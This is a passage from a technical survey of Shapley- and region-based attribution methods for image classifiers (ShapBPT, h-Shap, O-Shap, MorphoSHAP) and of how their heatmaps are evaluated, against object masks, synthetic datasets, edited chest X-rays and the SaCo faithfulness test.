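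Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, replace the rectangles with a binary partition tree, a structure that engineers first developed for describing images in video coding. The algorithm starts with every pixel as its own region and repeatedly merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest distance

$$\text{dist}(T_i,T_j) = \text{clr}^2 \cdot \text{area} \cdot \sqrt{\text{perimeter}}$$

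All three terms describe the region that the merger would create. The colour term squares the difference between the highest and lowest values in each colour channel and adds up the results. A merger across the edge between a white sail and a blue sky might span five times the colour range of a merger within the sail, which would make the distance 25 times as large for the same area and perimeter. The area term delays large mergers, which keeps the tree balanced, and the perimeter term discourages ragged shapes. A 224 by 224 pixel image takes 50,175 mergers, none of which requires running the model.

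On 100 images, Rashid and colleagues tested how much each term contributes to overlap with object masks. The best achievable intersection over union fell by 3.8% without the perimeter term and by 24.4% without the colour term. They couldn't leave out the area term because the trees became too unbalanced.

### Splitting regions under a budget

The scores come from working down the tree. For a pixel $i$ in region $T$, with a set $Q$ of other regions already visible, the Owen value is

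$$\Omega_i(Q,T)=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q\cup T_2,\,T_1)+\tfrac12\,\Omega_i(Q,\,T_1) & \text{if } T \text{ splits into } T_1 \text{ and } T_2,\ i\in T_1\\[4pt] \tfrac{1}{|T|}\,\big(v(Q\cup T)-v(Q)\big) & \text{if } T \text{ does not split}\end{cases}$$

The first line averages two cases, one with the sibling region $T_2$ visible and one without it. The second line measures what the whole region adds and divides this evenly among its pixels.

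In the example, suppose the tree first separates the water from the boat and then splits the boat into hull and sail. Without the water, the hull adds 0.3 if the sail is missing and 0.6 if it is visible, an average of 0.45. With the water, it adds 0.4 or 0.6, an average of 0.5. The hull's score is the average of 0.45 and 0.5, which is 0.475, as in the table. If the algorithm stopped before splitting the boat, the boat would get 0.8 as a whole, and all its pixels would have the same score.

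Each split takes two new runs of the model and creates four new calculations, since each of the two parts needs a score with and without the other. Expanding a balanced tree to depth $d$ therefore takes $\tfrac23(4^d-1)$ runs. A tree of depth 5 has 32 regions and takes 682 runs, whereas exact Shapley values for 32 regions would take more than four billion. But depth 6 takes 2,730 runs, so a budget of 1,000 isn't enough to expand the whole tree to that depth.

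ShapBPT therefore refines only part of the tree. According to the main text of the paper, it repeatedly splits the region with the highest total score until the budget runs out. The pseudocode in the appendix instead picks the calculation with the largest weight. Since every split halves the weight, that rule would expand the tree level by level, regardless of the model's outputs. Only the rule in the main text directs the budget to the regions that affect the model's output. However, it may never split a region that contains strong evidence both for and against the class, because the region's total score can be near zero.

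### Results on Swin and ViT-Base

Rashid and colleagues tested ShapBPT on seven tasks with budgets of 100, 500 and 1,000 runs. Four of the tasks used ImageNet-S50, a set of photographs from 50 ImageNet classes with outlines of the objects. In three of these, they explained 574 predictions of a ResNet-50, 621 of a Swin transformer and 593 of ViT-Base/16. The fourth used a simple artificial model. They mainly compared ShapBPT with SHAP's rectangles and LIME, using the same budgets, but also with Grad-CAM and several other gradient-based methods.

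The evaluation used four scores: the area under the insertion curve, the area under the deletion curve, the intersection over union at each map's best threshold, and the intersection over union averaged over all thresholds. The average can't get close to 1. If an object fills a quarter of the image, even a map that ranks all the object's pixels first scores only about 0.47.

On Swin, ShapBPT did best on all four scores. Rashid and colleagues describe its maps as clear and focused, while the other methods attributed much of the prediction to the background. On ViT-Base, they report only that ShapBPT scored significantly better than SHAP's rectangles. They plot the scores for both transformers but don't give numerical values. Their significance tests show that the methods aren't all equally good, but not that ShapBPT is better than any particular one.

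*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) reports numerical results for the two kinds of tree on ViT-B/16, using ImageNet and four other datasets: galaxies, satellite images, birds and tissue samples.

| Dataset | Deletion: rectangles | Deletion: ShapBPT | Insertion: rectangles | Insertion: ShapBPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.244 | 0.215 | 0.771 | 0.866 |
| Galaxy10 | 0.061 | 0.067 | 0.862 | 0.833 |
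| EuroSAT | 0.385 | 0.309 | 0.649 | 0.573 |
| Waterbirds | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.895 | 0.904 |
| TissueMNIST | 0.176 | 0.152 | 0.482 | 0.443 |

Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are better. ShapBPT wins both tests on ImageNet, loses both on galaxies, and wins one of the two on each of the other datasets. These results independently support its advantage on ordinary photographs, but the advantage doesn't extend to every kind of image. On this model, ShapBPT took 0.34 seconds per image, while KernelSHAP on 50 superpixels took 1.35 seconds. Unlike ViT Shapley, ShapBPT needs no training.

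All these results depend on the filler that replaces missing pixels. Rashid and colleagues used uniform grey in the ResNet experiment. They don't name a filler for the Swin or ViT-Base experiments, but they describe the first as replicating the ResNet setup and the second as similar to it, which implies grey again. Dropping tokens instead would not have been simple, because Swin needs a complete grid and the regions cut across patches.

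Filling removed regions with grey may work less well for ShapBPT than for methods that use rectangles. When a region follows the edge of the boat exactly, the grey hole keeps the boat's outline, and Balasubramanian and Feizi's ResNet-50 used such outlines. If a transformer can use them too, removing the boat lowers the output too little, so the boat's score is too low.

### The preference study

Rashid and colleagues also asked 20 graduate students to rank four maps for each of four pictures: a butterfly, a ladybird, a street sign and a bench. The students had a background in machine learning but no in-depth knowledge of explanation methods, and they didn't know which method had produced each map.

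| Method | Ranked first | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| ShapBPT | 51% | 1.79 |
| Grad-CAM | 33% | 2.41 |
| LIME | 10% | 2.56 |
| SHAP's rectangles | 6% | 3.24 |

ShapBPT's lead over the rectangles was statistically significant (p = 0.00008), but its leads over Grad-CAM (p = 0.079) and LIME (p = 0.092) were not, at the usual threshold of 0.05. The maps explained the ResNet-50, not a transformer, and Rashid and colleagues call the study small and preliminary.

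The students said they preferred crisp maps with little noise. Their preference is useful for designing displays, but they had no way to tell which map matched the model's reasoning. For example, a sharp outline of a ladybird looks convincing even if the classifier relied on the leaf.

### Do the regions inflate the overlap scores?

Hand-drawn object masks follow many of the same edges as ShapBPT's regions, so a map made of these regions may overlap well with a mask even when it misrepresents what the model used. Suppose a model recognises a boat only by an emblem on the sail that covers a tenth of the boat. A faithful map would highlight only the emblem, and its intersection over union with the boat's mask would be 0.1. If ShapBPT used up its model evaluations before splitting the boat, it would spread the emblem's score evenly over the whole boat, and its intersection over union would be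 1.0.

The objection has a limit, because the tree determines only where the borders run, and which regions score highly depends on the model's outputs. If the model relied on the lake, ShapBPT should credit the lake, and its map would trace the shoreline and do badly in an overlap test. Regions that follow edges raise the overlap score when some of the evidence lies on the object, or when the tree has merged the object with the region that contains the evidence.

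Rashid and colleagues acknowledge that a model may not use the region inside the mask, but argue that this shouldn't bias the overlap scores because all the methods face the same conditions. This argument isn't convincing, because the mismatch between the mask and the region the model uses favours methods whose errors happen to have the shape of an object. For example, a method's overlap score falls if it wrongly spreads credit over a rectangle, but rises if it wrongly spreads credit over the boat.

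Their second reply is the experiment with the artificial model, whose correct explanation is known. For an object mask $G$, the model's output is the share of the mask that is visible:

$$v(S) = \frac{|S\cap G|}{|G|}$$

Every pixel in the mask contributes $1/|G|$ in any context, and every other pixel contributes nothing. The Owen values therefore equal the Shapley values for every tree, and a map can be wrong only if the budget runs out before the regions fit the mask. The model also needs no filler. On 574 images, ShapBPT scored better than SHAP's rectangles at all three budgets. When Rashid and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 2,000 runs, the rectangles needed many more runs to reach scores similar to ShapBPT's.

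The experiment shows that ShapBPT finds an object-shaped region faster, which helps if the model uses the whole object. It doesn't address the case of the emblem, because the artificial model relies on exactly the region that scores highest in the overlap test. The same formula could test the objection if $G$ were the emblem, or a disc covering part of the boat and part of the lake. No colour edge follows the border of such a disc, so the colour-based tree might need at least as many splits as the rectangles.

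Insertion and deletion are better evidence here because they don't use the mask. On the ResNet-50, the rectangles did slightly better than ShapBPT on insertion and worse on deletion, while ShapBPT was particularly strong on overlap. One would expect this pattern if the regions' shape accounted for part of ShapBPT's lead on overlap. The ImageNet results for ViT-B/16 show that the colour-based tree can also improve the ranking of pixels by their effect on the model. It is unknown how much of the overlap score comes from this improvement and how much from the borders alone.

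### h-Shap

Some methods reduce the computation further by making stronger assumptions about the model. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) introduces h-Shap, which divides the image into four quadrants and calculates their exact Shapley values. This takes 16 model runs, one for each possible set of quadrants. h-Shap then discards every quadrant whose score isn't above a threshold and divides the rest into four again. Finding a single relevant square of 7 by 7 pixels in a 224 by 224 image takes five rounds, or 80 runs. In the final map, all the relevant squares have the same score and everything else has a score of zero.

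h-Shap needs less computation because it removes everything outside a quadrant when dividing it, whereas ShapBPT tests each region with and without its neighbours. Teneggi and colleagues prove that h-Shap still gives the exact Shapley values if any one relevant region is enough for a positive prediction. For example, a blood sample is infected if it contains at least one infected cell.

h-Shap fails when the model needs several regions together. Suppose the model recognises a boat only when both the hull and the sail are visible, and these lie in different quadrants. The first round gives credit to both quadrants. But when h-Shap examines the sail's quadrant, the hull is missing, so no part of the sail changes the output and the sail disappears from the map. Teneggi and colleagues show a related failure on blood cells. Once the squares are much smaller than a cell, the model can't recognise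 the cell from any one of them, and the map breaks down. Quadrant borders can also cut through a relevant object, so they suggest shifting the grid and averaging the results.

They tested h-Shap on images of crosses among other geometric shapes, malaria parasites in blood samples, and green traffic lights. It located the relevant objects more accurately than the other Shapley methods and ran 10 to 100 times faster. All three classifiers were convolutional networks trained for binary classification. A classifier with 1,000 classes is much less likely to satisfy the assumption, because it may combine the object with its surroundings.

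### O-Shap and Explain Any Concept

ShapBPT's tree depends only on the image. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (Zhou, Xiao and Weng, 2026) also uses the model to build the tree. O-Shap starts with segments enclosed by detected edges, then runs the model on each segment by itself, with the rest of the image filled with the average colour. It merges neighbouring segments that give similar outputs, and calculates Owen values for the resulting tree.

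The aim is a consistent tree, in which any region that contains a recognisable dog's face also counts as a dog. Zhou and colleagues' proof that O-Shap's trees have this property assumes that a merged region's output is the average of its parts' outputs. Neural networks don't generally behave this way. In the example above, the hull alone gives 0.3 and the sail alone 0.2, but together they give 0.8, not the average of 0.25. A small segment on a plain background may also give the model very little information. If most segments' outputs are near zero, they are too similar to provide much guidance about which segments to merge.

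On ImageNet-S50 with a ResNet-50, O-Shap had the highest mean intersection over union, at 0.338, compared with 0.278 for SHAP and 0.225 for h-Shap. It was the lowest of the three on a score based on bounding boxes, with 0.471 against 0.615 for SHAP and 0.494 for h-Shap. The objection about object-shaped regions applies to O-Shap too, since edges determine its smallest segments. Zhou and colleagues also list a measure based on the model's response to altered images, but they don't report it in their table of ImageNet results. They tested no transformers and didn't compare O-Shap with ShapBPT.

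Explain Any Concept (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gets its regions from Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects. It calculates Shapley values for these regions once and does not refine the regions. Rashid and colleagues point out that its explanations, like LIME's, therefore depend on the first segmentation containing every relevant region. If Segment Anything outlines the boat but not the emblem, the method cannot show that the emblem mattered, however many times it runs the model.

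A tree would allow such refinement, but Segment Anything doesn't produce one. Its outlines can overlap, and it doesn't record which ones are parts of others. For future work, Rashid and colleagues suggest painting the outlines onto the image from largest to smallest to remove the overlaps, then merging neighbours into a tree.

### MorphoSHAP

Prabhakaran and colleagues want an explanation to describe the evidence as well as locate it. Their method, MorphoSHAP, converts the image to greyscale and, at each brightness level, finds the connected areas that are darker or brighter than that level. It fills the holes in these areas to produce shapes, and any two shapes are either separate or nested. It assigns each shape one of eight size levels and a name such as "circle", "rectangle" or "elongated". KernelSHAP then estimates a Shapley value for every shape, replacing missing shapes with grey.

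MorphoSHAP can present its result as a heatmap or as a sentence, such as one saying that a large elongated structure and a small circular one support the prediction. The shape names also make it possible to combine explanations of many images, which is difficult with superpixels because they differ from image to image. However, the names aren't always right. On 493 pictures of traffic signs, MorphoSHAP found and correctly named the sign's shape in 74% of cases.

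On ViT-B/16 and ImageNet, MorphoSHAP scored 0.165 for deletion and 0.892 for insertion, better than ShapBPT's 0.215 and 0.866. These scores aren't comparable, because Prabhakaran and colleagues add and remove whole shapes when they test MorphoSHAP, while the other methods use their own units. MorphoSHAP probably uses few shapes, since in a separate test its scores stopped changing once KernelSHAP had 256 samples, which is the number of possible combinations of eight shapes. Scores can rise or fall much faster over eight large steps than when pixels are added or removed gradually. The average insertion score also varied with the filler. Across five alternatives to grey, it ranged from 0.786 with black to 0.882 with the image's average colour.

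MorphoSHAP could miss a spurious feature in the background, because it leaves everything outside the shapes visible in every run and never scores it. If the lake belonged to no shape, a model that recognised boats by water would still give a high output with all the shapes removed, and the map would show only small contributions from the boat.

In one study, 43 participants guessed what an object was after seeing only the part of the picture that a method ranked highest. They were right 91.7% of the time with Grad-CAM, 89.7% with MorphoSHAP, 85.6% with ShapBPT and 81.6% with SHAP's rectangles. When they saw all the heatmaps at once, along with the correct label, they chose MorphoSHAP's as the best in 60.1% of trials and ShapBPT's in 24.6%. Scores on the guessing task are higher for maps that highlight the object, whether or not the classifier relied on it. If a classifier recognised boats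 by the water around them, a faithful map would score badly because nobody could identify a boat from a patch of lake.

### Superpixels as tokens

*A Spitting Image* (Aasan, Kolbjørnsen and colleagues, 2024) avoids the mismatch between superpixels and square patches by training a transformer whose tokens are superpixels. The model, SPiT, starts from single pixels and joins each region to its most similar neighbour. Four rounds of merging produce about as many tokens as a grid of 16×16-pixel patches. Each token encodes its region's colours, texture, shape and position.

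SPiT classified images about as accurately as a transformer with square patches when it had the texture information, and did worse without it. Aasan and colleagues then tested whether removing the regions that attention marked as important changed the prediction more than removing those that LIME selected. Attention was the better guide for SPiT, but LIME was better for the ordinary transformer and for a third model with randomly shaped tokens. The third model serves as a control, and its result suggests that attention improved because SPiT's tokens follow the image's edges, not simply because they are irregular.

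The test measured the model's response, so a good overlap with object outlines can't account for the result. But the tokens are part of SPiT's design, and the explanations apply only to SPiT. When Aasan and colleagues gave superpixel tokens to a transformer trained on square patches, it classified images poorly, so the approach can't explain a model already trained in the usual way.

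## Checking maps against object masks: a benchmark of thirteen methods

Most attribution methods come with their designers' own tests, which use different models and images, so their localisation scores are hard to compare. In August 2026, Nishankar and colleagues published *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark that runs 13 methods on eight models with the same images and settings. Its results show how much a method's score depends on the localisation measure and the model being explained.

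The benchmark uses 1,000 validation photographs from ImageNet-S, which adds object outlines to ImageNet. The models are the convolutional network ResNet-50, the original ViT-B/16, the hierarchical transformers Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, the part-convolutional MobileViT-v2, and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention.

Six of the methods use gradients at the pixels: Saliency, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Input×Gradient, GradientSHAP (which estimates Shapley values from gradients) and VarGrad (SmoothGrad with the variance instead of the mean). Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++ use feature maps. The benchmark ran attention rollout and AttnLRP only on ViT-B/16. LIME, RISE and occlusion remove parts of the image. Occlusion does this by sliding a blank square across the image and recording how far the prediction falls.

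### Why a random point scores 0.6

In the benchmark's pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest-valued pixel falls within the smallest rectangle around the object's outline. These rectangles cover 59% of the image on average, so a random point should score about 0.59, and random points scored 0.61. Most of the objects are also near the center, so any compact map that peaks near the middle scores even higher. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven methods tested scored at least 0.92, which leaves little room to tell them apart.

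Much of the rectangle lies outside the object, whose outlined area averages 18% of the image, less than a third of the rectangle's share. The rectangle around the sailing boat would reach from the hull to the top of the mast and include a lot of sky, so a map that peaked in the sky beside the mast would count as a hit.

Nishankar and colleagues therefore also used the energy-based pointing game, which counts every pixel and uses the exact outline. If $m_p$ is the score of pixel $p$ and $G$ is the set of pixels inside the outline, the result is

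$$\text{energy score} = \frac{\sum_{p \in G} m_p}{\sum_p m_p}$$

A map with 5 of its 10 points on the boat scores 0.5. A map that spreads its points evenly scores the fraction of the image inside the object's outline, which averages 0.18.

| Model | Grad-CAM: pointing | VarGrad: pointing | LIME: pointing | Grad-CAM: energy | VarGrad: energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
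| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

On Swin-B, Grad-CAM hit the rectangle in every image but put only about half of its total score on the object. None of the six methods evaluated with the energy test scored above 0.60 on any model.

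Nishankar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM appears dominant largely because maps are scored against a rectangle, since VarGrad equals or beats it on five of the eight models by the energy score. But VarGrad already did so on four models in the ordinary pointing game, and Grad-CAM still has the higher energy score on ViT-B/16, Swin-B and MaxViT-S. Switching to the energy score changes the two methods' scores much more than it changes which one scores higher.

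A score of 0.51 also doesn't mean that half of the model's evidence lay in the background. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM computes a 7 by 7 grid of scores and enlarges it 32 times in each direction, so even a map that highlights the right place extends past the edges of a narrow object such as a mast.

The random level of 0.18 is easy to beat when objects are central. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues report that the fixed central blob, which beat most methods on average precision, also saturates the pointing game. The benchmark doesn't give the blob's energy score. If an object covered 18% of the picture and lay entirely within a uniform blob covering 30%, the blob would score 0.60, as high as the best result in the table. Its average would be lower because real objects vary in shape and position, but it would still be a harder baseline to beat than a uniform map.

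### Rankings that change with the model

Nishankar and colleagues tested whether a method that does well on one model also does well on others. They ranked the methods on each model by the pointing game and correlated the rankings for every pair of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two rankings are identical, and shuffled rankings average 0. The average correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval from 0.21 to 0.48. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. A method's results on a convolutional network are therefore a poor basis for choosing it for a transformer.

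Saturation probably explains part of this, since eight methods score between 0.92 and 0.98 and tiny differences decide their ranks. But the order doesn't appear more stable under the energy scores. For the six methods that have them, the published figures give a rank correlation of about −0.1 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, although six methods are too few for a precise estimate.

LIME had the steadiest results of the methods that ran on every model, with pointing scores between 0.80 and 0.94. Its average of 0.87 is about the same as Grad-CAM's and SmoothGrad's, but its scores never came near the random level. One likely reason is that LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it doesn't depend on how each architecture arranges its tokens or feature maps.

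LIME's maps were less stable than SmoothGrad's when the image changed slightly. On the benchmark's sensitivity measure, where lower is better, LIME scored between 1.3 and 3.2 and SmoothGrad between 0.2 and 0.7. LIME also took 1.5 seconds per image, compared with 21 milliseconds for SmoothGrad. Attention rollout was the most stable method on ViT-B/16, at 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat. They hit the rectangle only 64% of the time, hardly more often than a random point would.

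With only eight models, the significance tests could separate few of the methods. SmoothGrad had the best average rank in the pointing game, but it ranked significantly higher than only Saliency and Input×Gradient. Smaller differences in rank may be due to chance.

### Grad-CAM on linear attention

Grad-CAM's worst results were on the two EfficientViT models. On the larger one, its pointing score of 0.55 was below the random level, and its energy score of 0.27 was not far above random. These low scores seem to come from faults in Grad-CAM's maps rather than from the model relying on the background, because other methods placed the evidence on the object. In the pointing game on the same model, occlusion scored 0.88 and LIME 0.90. The earlier comparison with HiLRP also showed that Grad-CAM's scores had almost no correlation with Shapley values on this model.

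Two papers with the same first author give conflicting reasons. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues say that linear attention leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to use. In the benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues report that they checked and found a 7 by 7 map, the same size as in Swin and PVT. The benchmark's account is more credible because it rests on a direct check. Grad-CAM also can't work without a spatial feature map, yet the HiLRP paper itself lists Grad-CAM scores for both EfficientViT models.

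The benchmark's explanation is that linear attention spreads information from the whole image to every position, which leaves the final features too uniform to show where the object is. Over 20 images, the features' variation across positions, relative to their mean, was 0.29 in EfficientViT and 0.56 in Swin. But this explanation is incomplete, because Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on ViT-B/16, where every token can also attend to the entire image.

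Grad-CAM++ failed on a different set of models. Its weights are calculated by dividing by a combination of second and third derivatives. When that combination is close to zero, a tiny change in the image can change the map completely. On ViT-B/16, its pointing score was 0.49, but its energy score was 0.44, more than twice the uniform level. Much of the map's total score was on the object, even though the highest pixel often wasn't. In a separate run on MaxViT-S, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of 100 images.

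### Limits of the benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues used a single seed for the methods that involve random sampling. The models range from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so differences between architectures may be partly due to size.

The benchmark also replaced every score with its absolute value before testing the maps. Suppose a map gives the boat +6 and the lake −4, so the lake counted against "boat". With absolute values, the map's energy score is 6/10 = 0.6. If negative scores counted as zero, it would be 1.0. Using absolute values puts methods with signed scores, such as Input×Gradient, at a disadvantage against Grad-CAM and VarGrad, whose scores are never negative.

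The energy test covers only six of the 13 methods. It leaves out Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, attention rollout, AttnLRP and all three removal methods, including LIME. LIME's steady results therefore come only from the measure that saturates.

The number of images is also uncertain. The HiLRP paper lists the same pointing scores for Grad-CAM and most other methods, to two decimal places, but Nishankar and colleagues say that table used 100 images, not 1,000. Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 is clearly below the random level of 0.61 if the sample was 1,000 images, but if it was 100, the gap is only slightly larger than the standard error.

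### Synthetic images with a known answer

Even the energy score compares a map with a human mask, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM was wrong to place half of its total attribution on the background or whether the model used the background. Telling these apart requires images in which the location of the evidence is known independently of the map.

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple shapes on a plain grey surface. The model receives an image and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Neither the background nor the other objects show what the sphere is made of, so a model that answers correctly must have used the sphere, and a faithful map should highlight it. A second question about the same scene can require a different object, so a map that always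 highlights the largest or most central object fails.

The dataset has 39,761 of these simple questions and 100,000 complex ones. The right mask for a complex question is less clear. Counting the objects to the left of a grey cube, for example, involves both the cube and the objects being counted. Arras and colleagues therefore made several masks for each complex question, ranging from one that covers the objects singled out in the question to one that covers every object in the scene.

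They tested ten methods on a network that combines convolutional layers with a module for comparing objects. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Their main measure, mass accuracy, is the same ratio as the energy score. On the simple questions, layer-wise relevance propagation averaged 0.85, Integrated Gradients 0.71, SmoothGrad 0.60 and the plain gradient 0.49. Grad-CAM was one of the two worst methods, though it did much better on ResNet-50 in the 2026 benchmark. The scenes contain several small objects in random places, so a coarse map that peaks near the centre has no advantage.

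Arras and colleagues also tested the assumption behind their masks, that the network looks at the object a question is about. They used only questions about colour, because an object's colour can be seen only on the object itself, while its shape might be partly recognisable from a shadow. The scores of the three best methods rose by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the network was looking at the right object for the other questions too.

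The benchmark makes every method look better than it would in ordinary use, because Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the simple questions, and an ordinary user has no mask to choose them with. The settings mattered a good deal. Integrated Gradients, for example, scored 0.71 with the average colour as its starting image but only 0.27 with a black one. The study also tested no vision transformers, so it can't show which method is best for them.

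### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth did include ViT-B/16 in *FunnyBirds* (2023). They created 50 species of cartoon-like birds, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings, and rendered 50,500 images with varied backgrounds, lighting and viewpoints. Because they controlled the rendering, they could produce the same picture without the beak and measure how far the score for the species fell.

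To avoid missingness bias, Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training images. If the remaining parts fitted several species, they counted all of those species as correct.

They scored a map by summing the attribution within each part, then correlating the parts' ranking by attribution with their ranking by the drop in the model's score. They also tested whether maps depend on the class. For each bird, they picked two other species, each sharing a different pair of parts with it, and checked whether the map for each species gave more weight to the parts that species shared with the bird.

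Across 24 combinations of model and method, the ranking of the methods again differed between models. Grad-CAM seemed to work better on convolutional networks than on ViT-B/16. Attention rollout did well on the transformer, as did Chefer and colleagues' method, which had the second-highest overall score of all the combinations. Rollout's good result here conflicts with its near-random pointing score in the 2026 benchmark, though the images and measures are very different.

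Every method was weak at ranking the parts by importance, even when it found the right ones. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the methods are at fault or one number per part is too simple to describe the model. The reference values support the second explanation, because each is a leave-one-out score, which can be low for parts that carry the same information. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their test treats the parts as if the model processed them separately.

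Both synthetic datasets give up realism so that the correct answer is known. A photograph of a boat contains waves, reflections and a shoreline, any of which a model might use as a shortcut. A method could pass a test on cartoon birds and still fail to find such a shortcut in a photograph.

### Image grids

Another approach arranges several real photographs, each from a different class, in a grid. The map for "boat" should highlight the square containing the boat. The whole square counts as correct, including the water around the boat, so a faithful map of a model that recognises boats by water can still get a perfect score.

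For the same reason, a grid can't show whether the model used the boat or the water. It tests whether a map highlights the right picture, which is much easier than locating the evidence within that picture. Hesse and colleagues also warn that a grid may be unlike the model's training images. In a vision transformer, tokens from one picture can also attend to tokens from the others, so the evidence for "boat" may not stay in its own square.

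### Regions verified by editing

One can also keep real images and check by experiment that the marked region affects the model. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, did this for six models that answer written questions about images. They took chest X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities and asked each model whether there was evidence of the abnormality. They kept a question only if it passed three checks:

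1. The model answered correctly.
2. An image-editing model repainted the inside of the box without the abnormality, and the answer changed.
3. The editing model repainted everything outside the box instead, and the answer stayed the same.

Six models each answered 6,170 questions, and only 1,880 combinations of model and question, about 5%, passed all three checks. The share ranged from about 1.5% to 20% across models and datasets. On one dataset, Gemma3-4B answered 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed. MedGemma-4B, a version trained on medical data, answered fewer correctly, but 20% passed.

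A question can fail without the model having used the wrong region, for instance because the editing may have left traces of the abnormality. Every question also concerned an abnormality that was present, so the right answer was always "yes", and a model inclined to say "yes" could be correct without using the image much. Whatever the reason, an expert's box is poor evidence of what a model used, even when the model's answer is right.

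Xiong and colleagues then tested 11 attribution methods on the questions that passed. They turned each map into boxes and compared these with the experts' boxes. The table shows intersection over union (IoU) and precision, both in per cent. Precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the experts' boxes. The last row is their own method, MedFocus.

| Method | ImaGenome: IoU | ImaGenome: precision | VinDR-CXR: IoU | VinDR-CXR: precision | PadChest-GR: IoU | PadChest-GR: precision |
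|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weighted by gradients | 39.2 | 39.3 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 44.8 | 8.5 | 12.0 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Occlusion | 22.2 | 60.3 | 13.6 | 22.1 | 20.6 | 44.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 11.7 | 46.4 | 9.4 | 15.1 | 13.1 | 33.9 |
| Attention rollout | 2.7 | 12.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 9.3 |
| MedFocus | 54.3 | 64.7 | 14.9 | 16.0 | 33.0 | 41.1 |

Some of these scores mean little. Attention weighted by gradients, in the first row, had the highest IoU of the 11 existing methods on two of the three datasets. But it covered practically all of the experts' boxes on every dataset, and its precision was the same as its IoU. Both happen when a method highlights almost the entire X-ray.

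The rule for turning maps into boxes kept only the top 10% of non-zero scores, which is too little when the experts' box is large. Xiong and colleagues therefore adjusted the threshold for three methods, using separate images. Averaged over all the questions, the IoU of Integrated Gradients rose from 13.2 to 26.4, and that of occlusion from 20.4 to 25.8. But judging from the first row, highlighting the whole image would score about 26.3 on the same average.

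Xiong and colleagues conclude that no existing method reliably finds the evidence. Occlusion did somewhat better on precision. On ImaGenome, 60% of the area it highlighted was inside the experts' boxes, compared with 39% of the whole image, and on VinDR-CXR its precision was nearly three times the whole-image level. Occlusion therefore found something relevant, though it often missed most of the box. Attention rollout's precision was well below the whole-image level on all three datasets.

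A small highlighted area isn't necessarily a mistake, as with the emblem on the sail, because the editing test shows that something inside the box affected the answer, but not that all of it did. The test also doesn't rule out that the model used evidence outside the box, as Xiong and colleagues point out, and a map that showed this evidence would lose precision.

MedFocus blacks out named parts of the anatomy, such as the left lung or the heart, and reports the box around the part whose removal most lowers the probability of the answer. It had the best IoU on all three datasets. Part of its lead may come from the shape of its regions, as with ShapBPT, because experts' boxes for chest abnormalities often cover a whole lung or the heart. Its list of regions also comes from ImaGenome, the dataset where it did best. On VinDR-CXR, where the experts' boxes are much smaller, its IoU was only slightly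 higher than occlusion's (14.9 to 13.6), and its precision was lower.

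## Checking maps against the model's own response: the SaCo test

Object masks and experts' boxes mark what people consider the evidence, which may not be what the model used. The alternative is to remove the regions a map scores highly and measure how the model responds. Insertion and deletion curves do this, but they ignore the sizes of the scores and mix the effects of different regions. The salience-guided faithfulness coefficient (SaCo), a test from 2024, addresses both problems. A further difficulty, raised in later work, is that a masked image can produce the right output for the wrong reasons.

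### What insertion and deletion curves leave out

A deletion curve depends only on the order of the scores. If one map gives each boat pixel a score of 10 and each water pixel a score of 1, and another map gives them 1.1 and 1, the boat pixels are deleted first in both cases and the two curves are identical. Yet the first map implies that the boat pixels mattered ten times as much as the water pixels, while the second implies that they mattered about equally.

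The curves are also cumulative. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, give the example of an elephant under an open sky. The sky has the lowest scores, so it disappears only after the elephant has gone, and the curve can't show what removing the sky alone would do. They also removed pixels from a photograph of a linnet, a small finch, in the order set by each of three maps. With each map, removing the top 30% of pixels lowered ViT-B's confidence by more than 0.9, and removing the rest made little difference. All three maps therefore scored well, although one was random.

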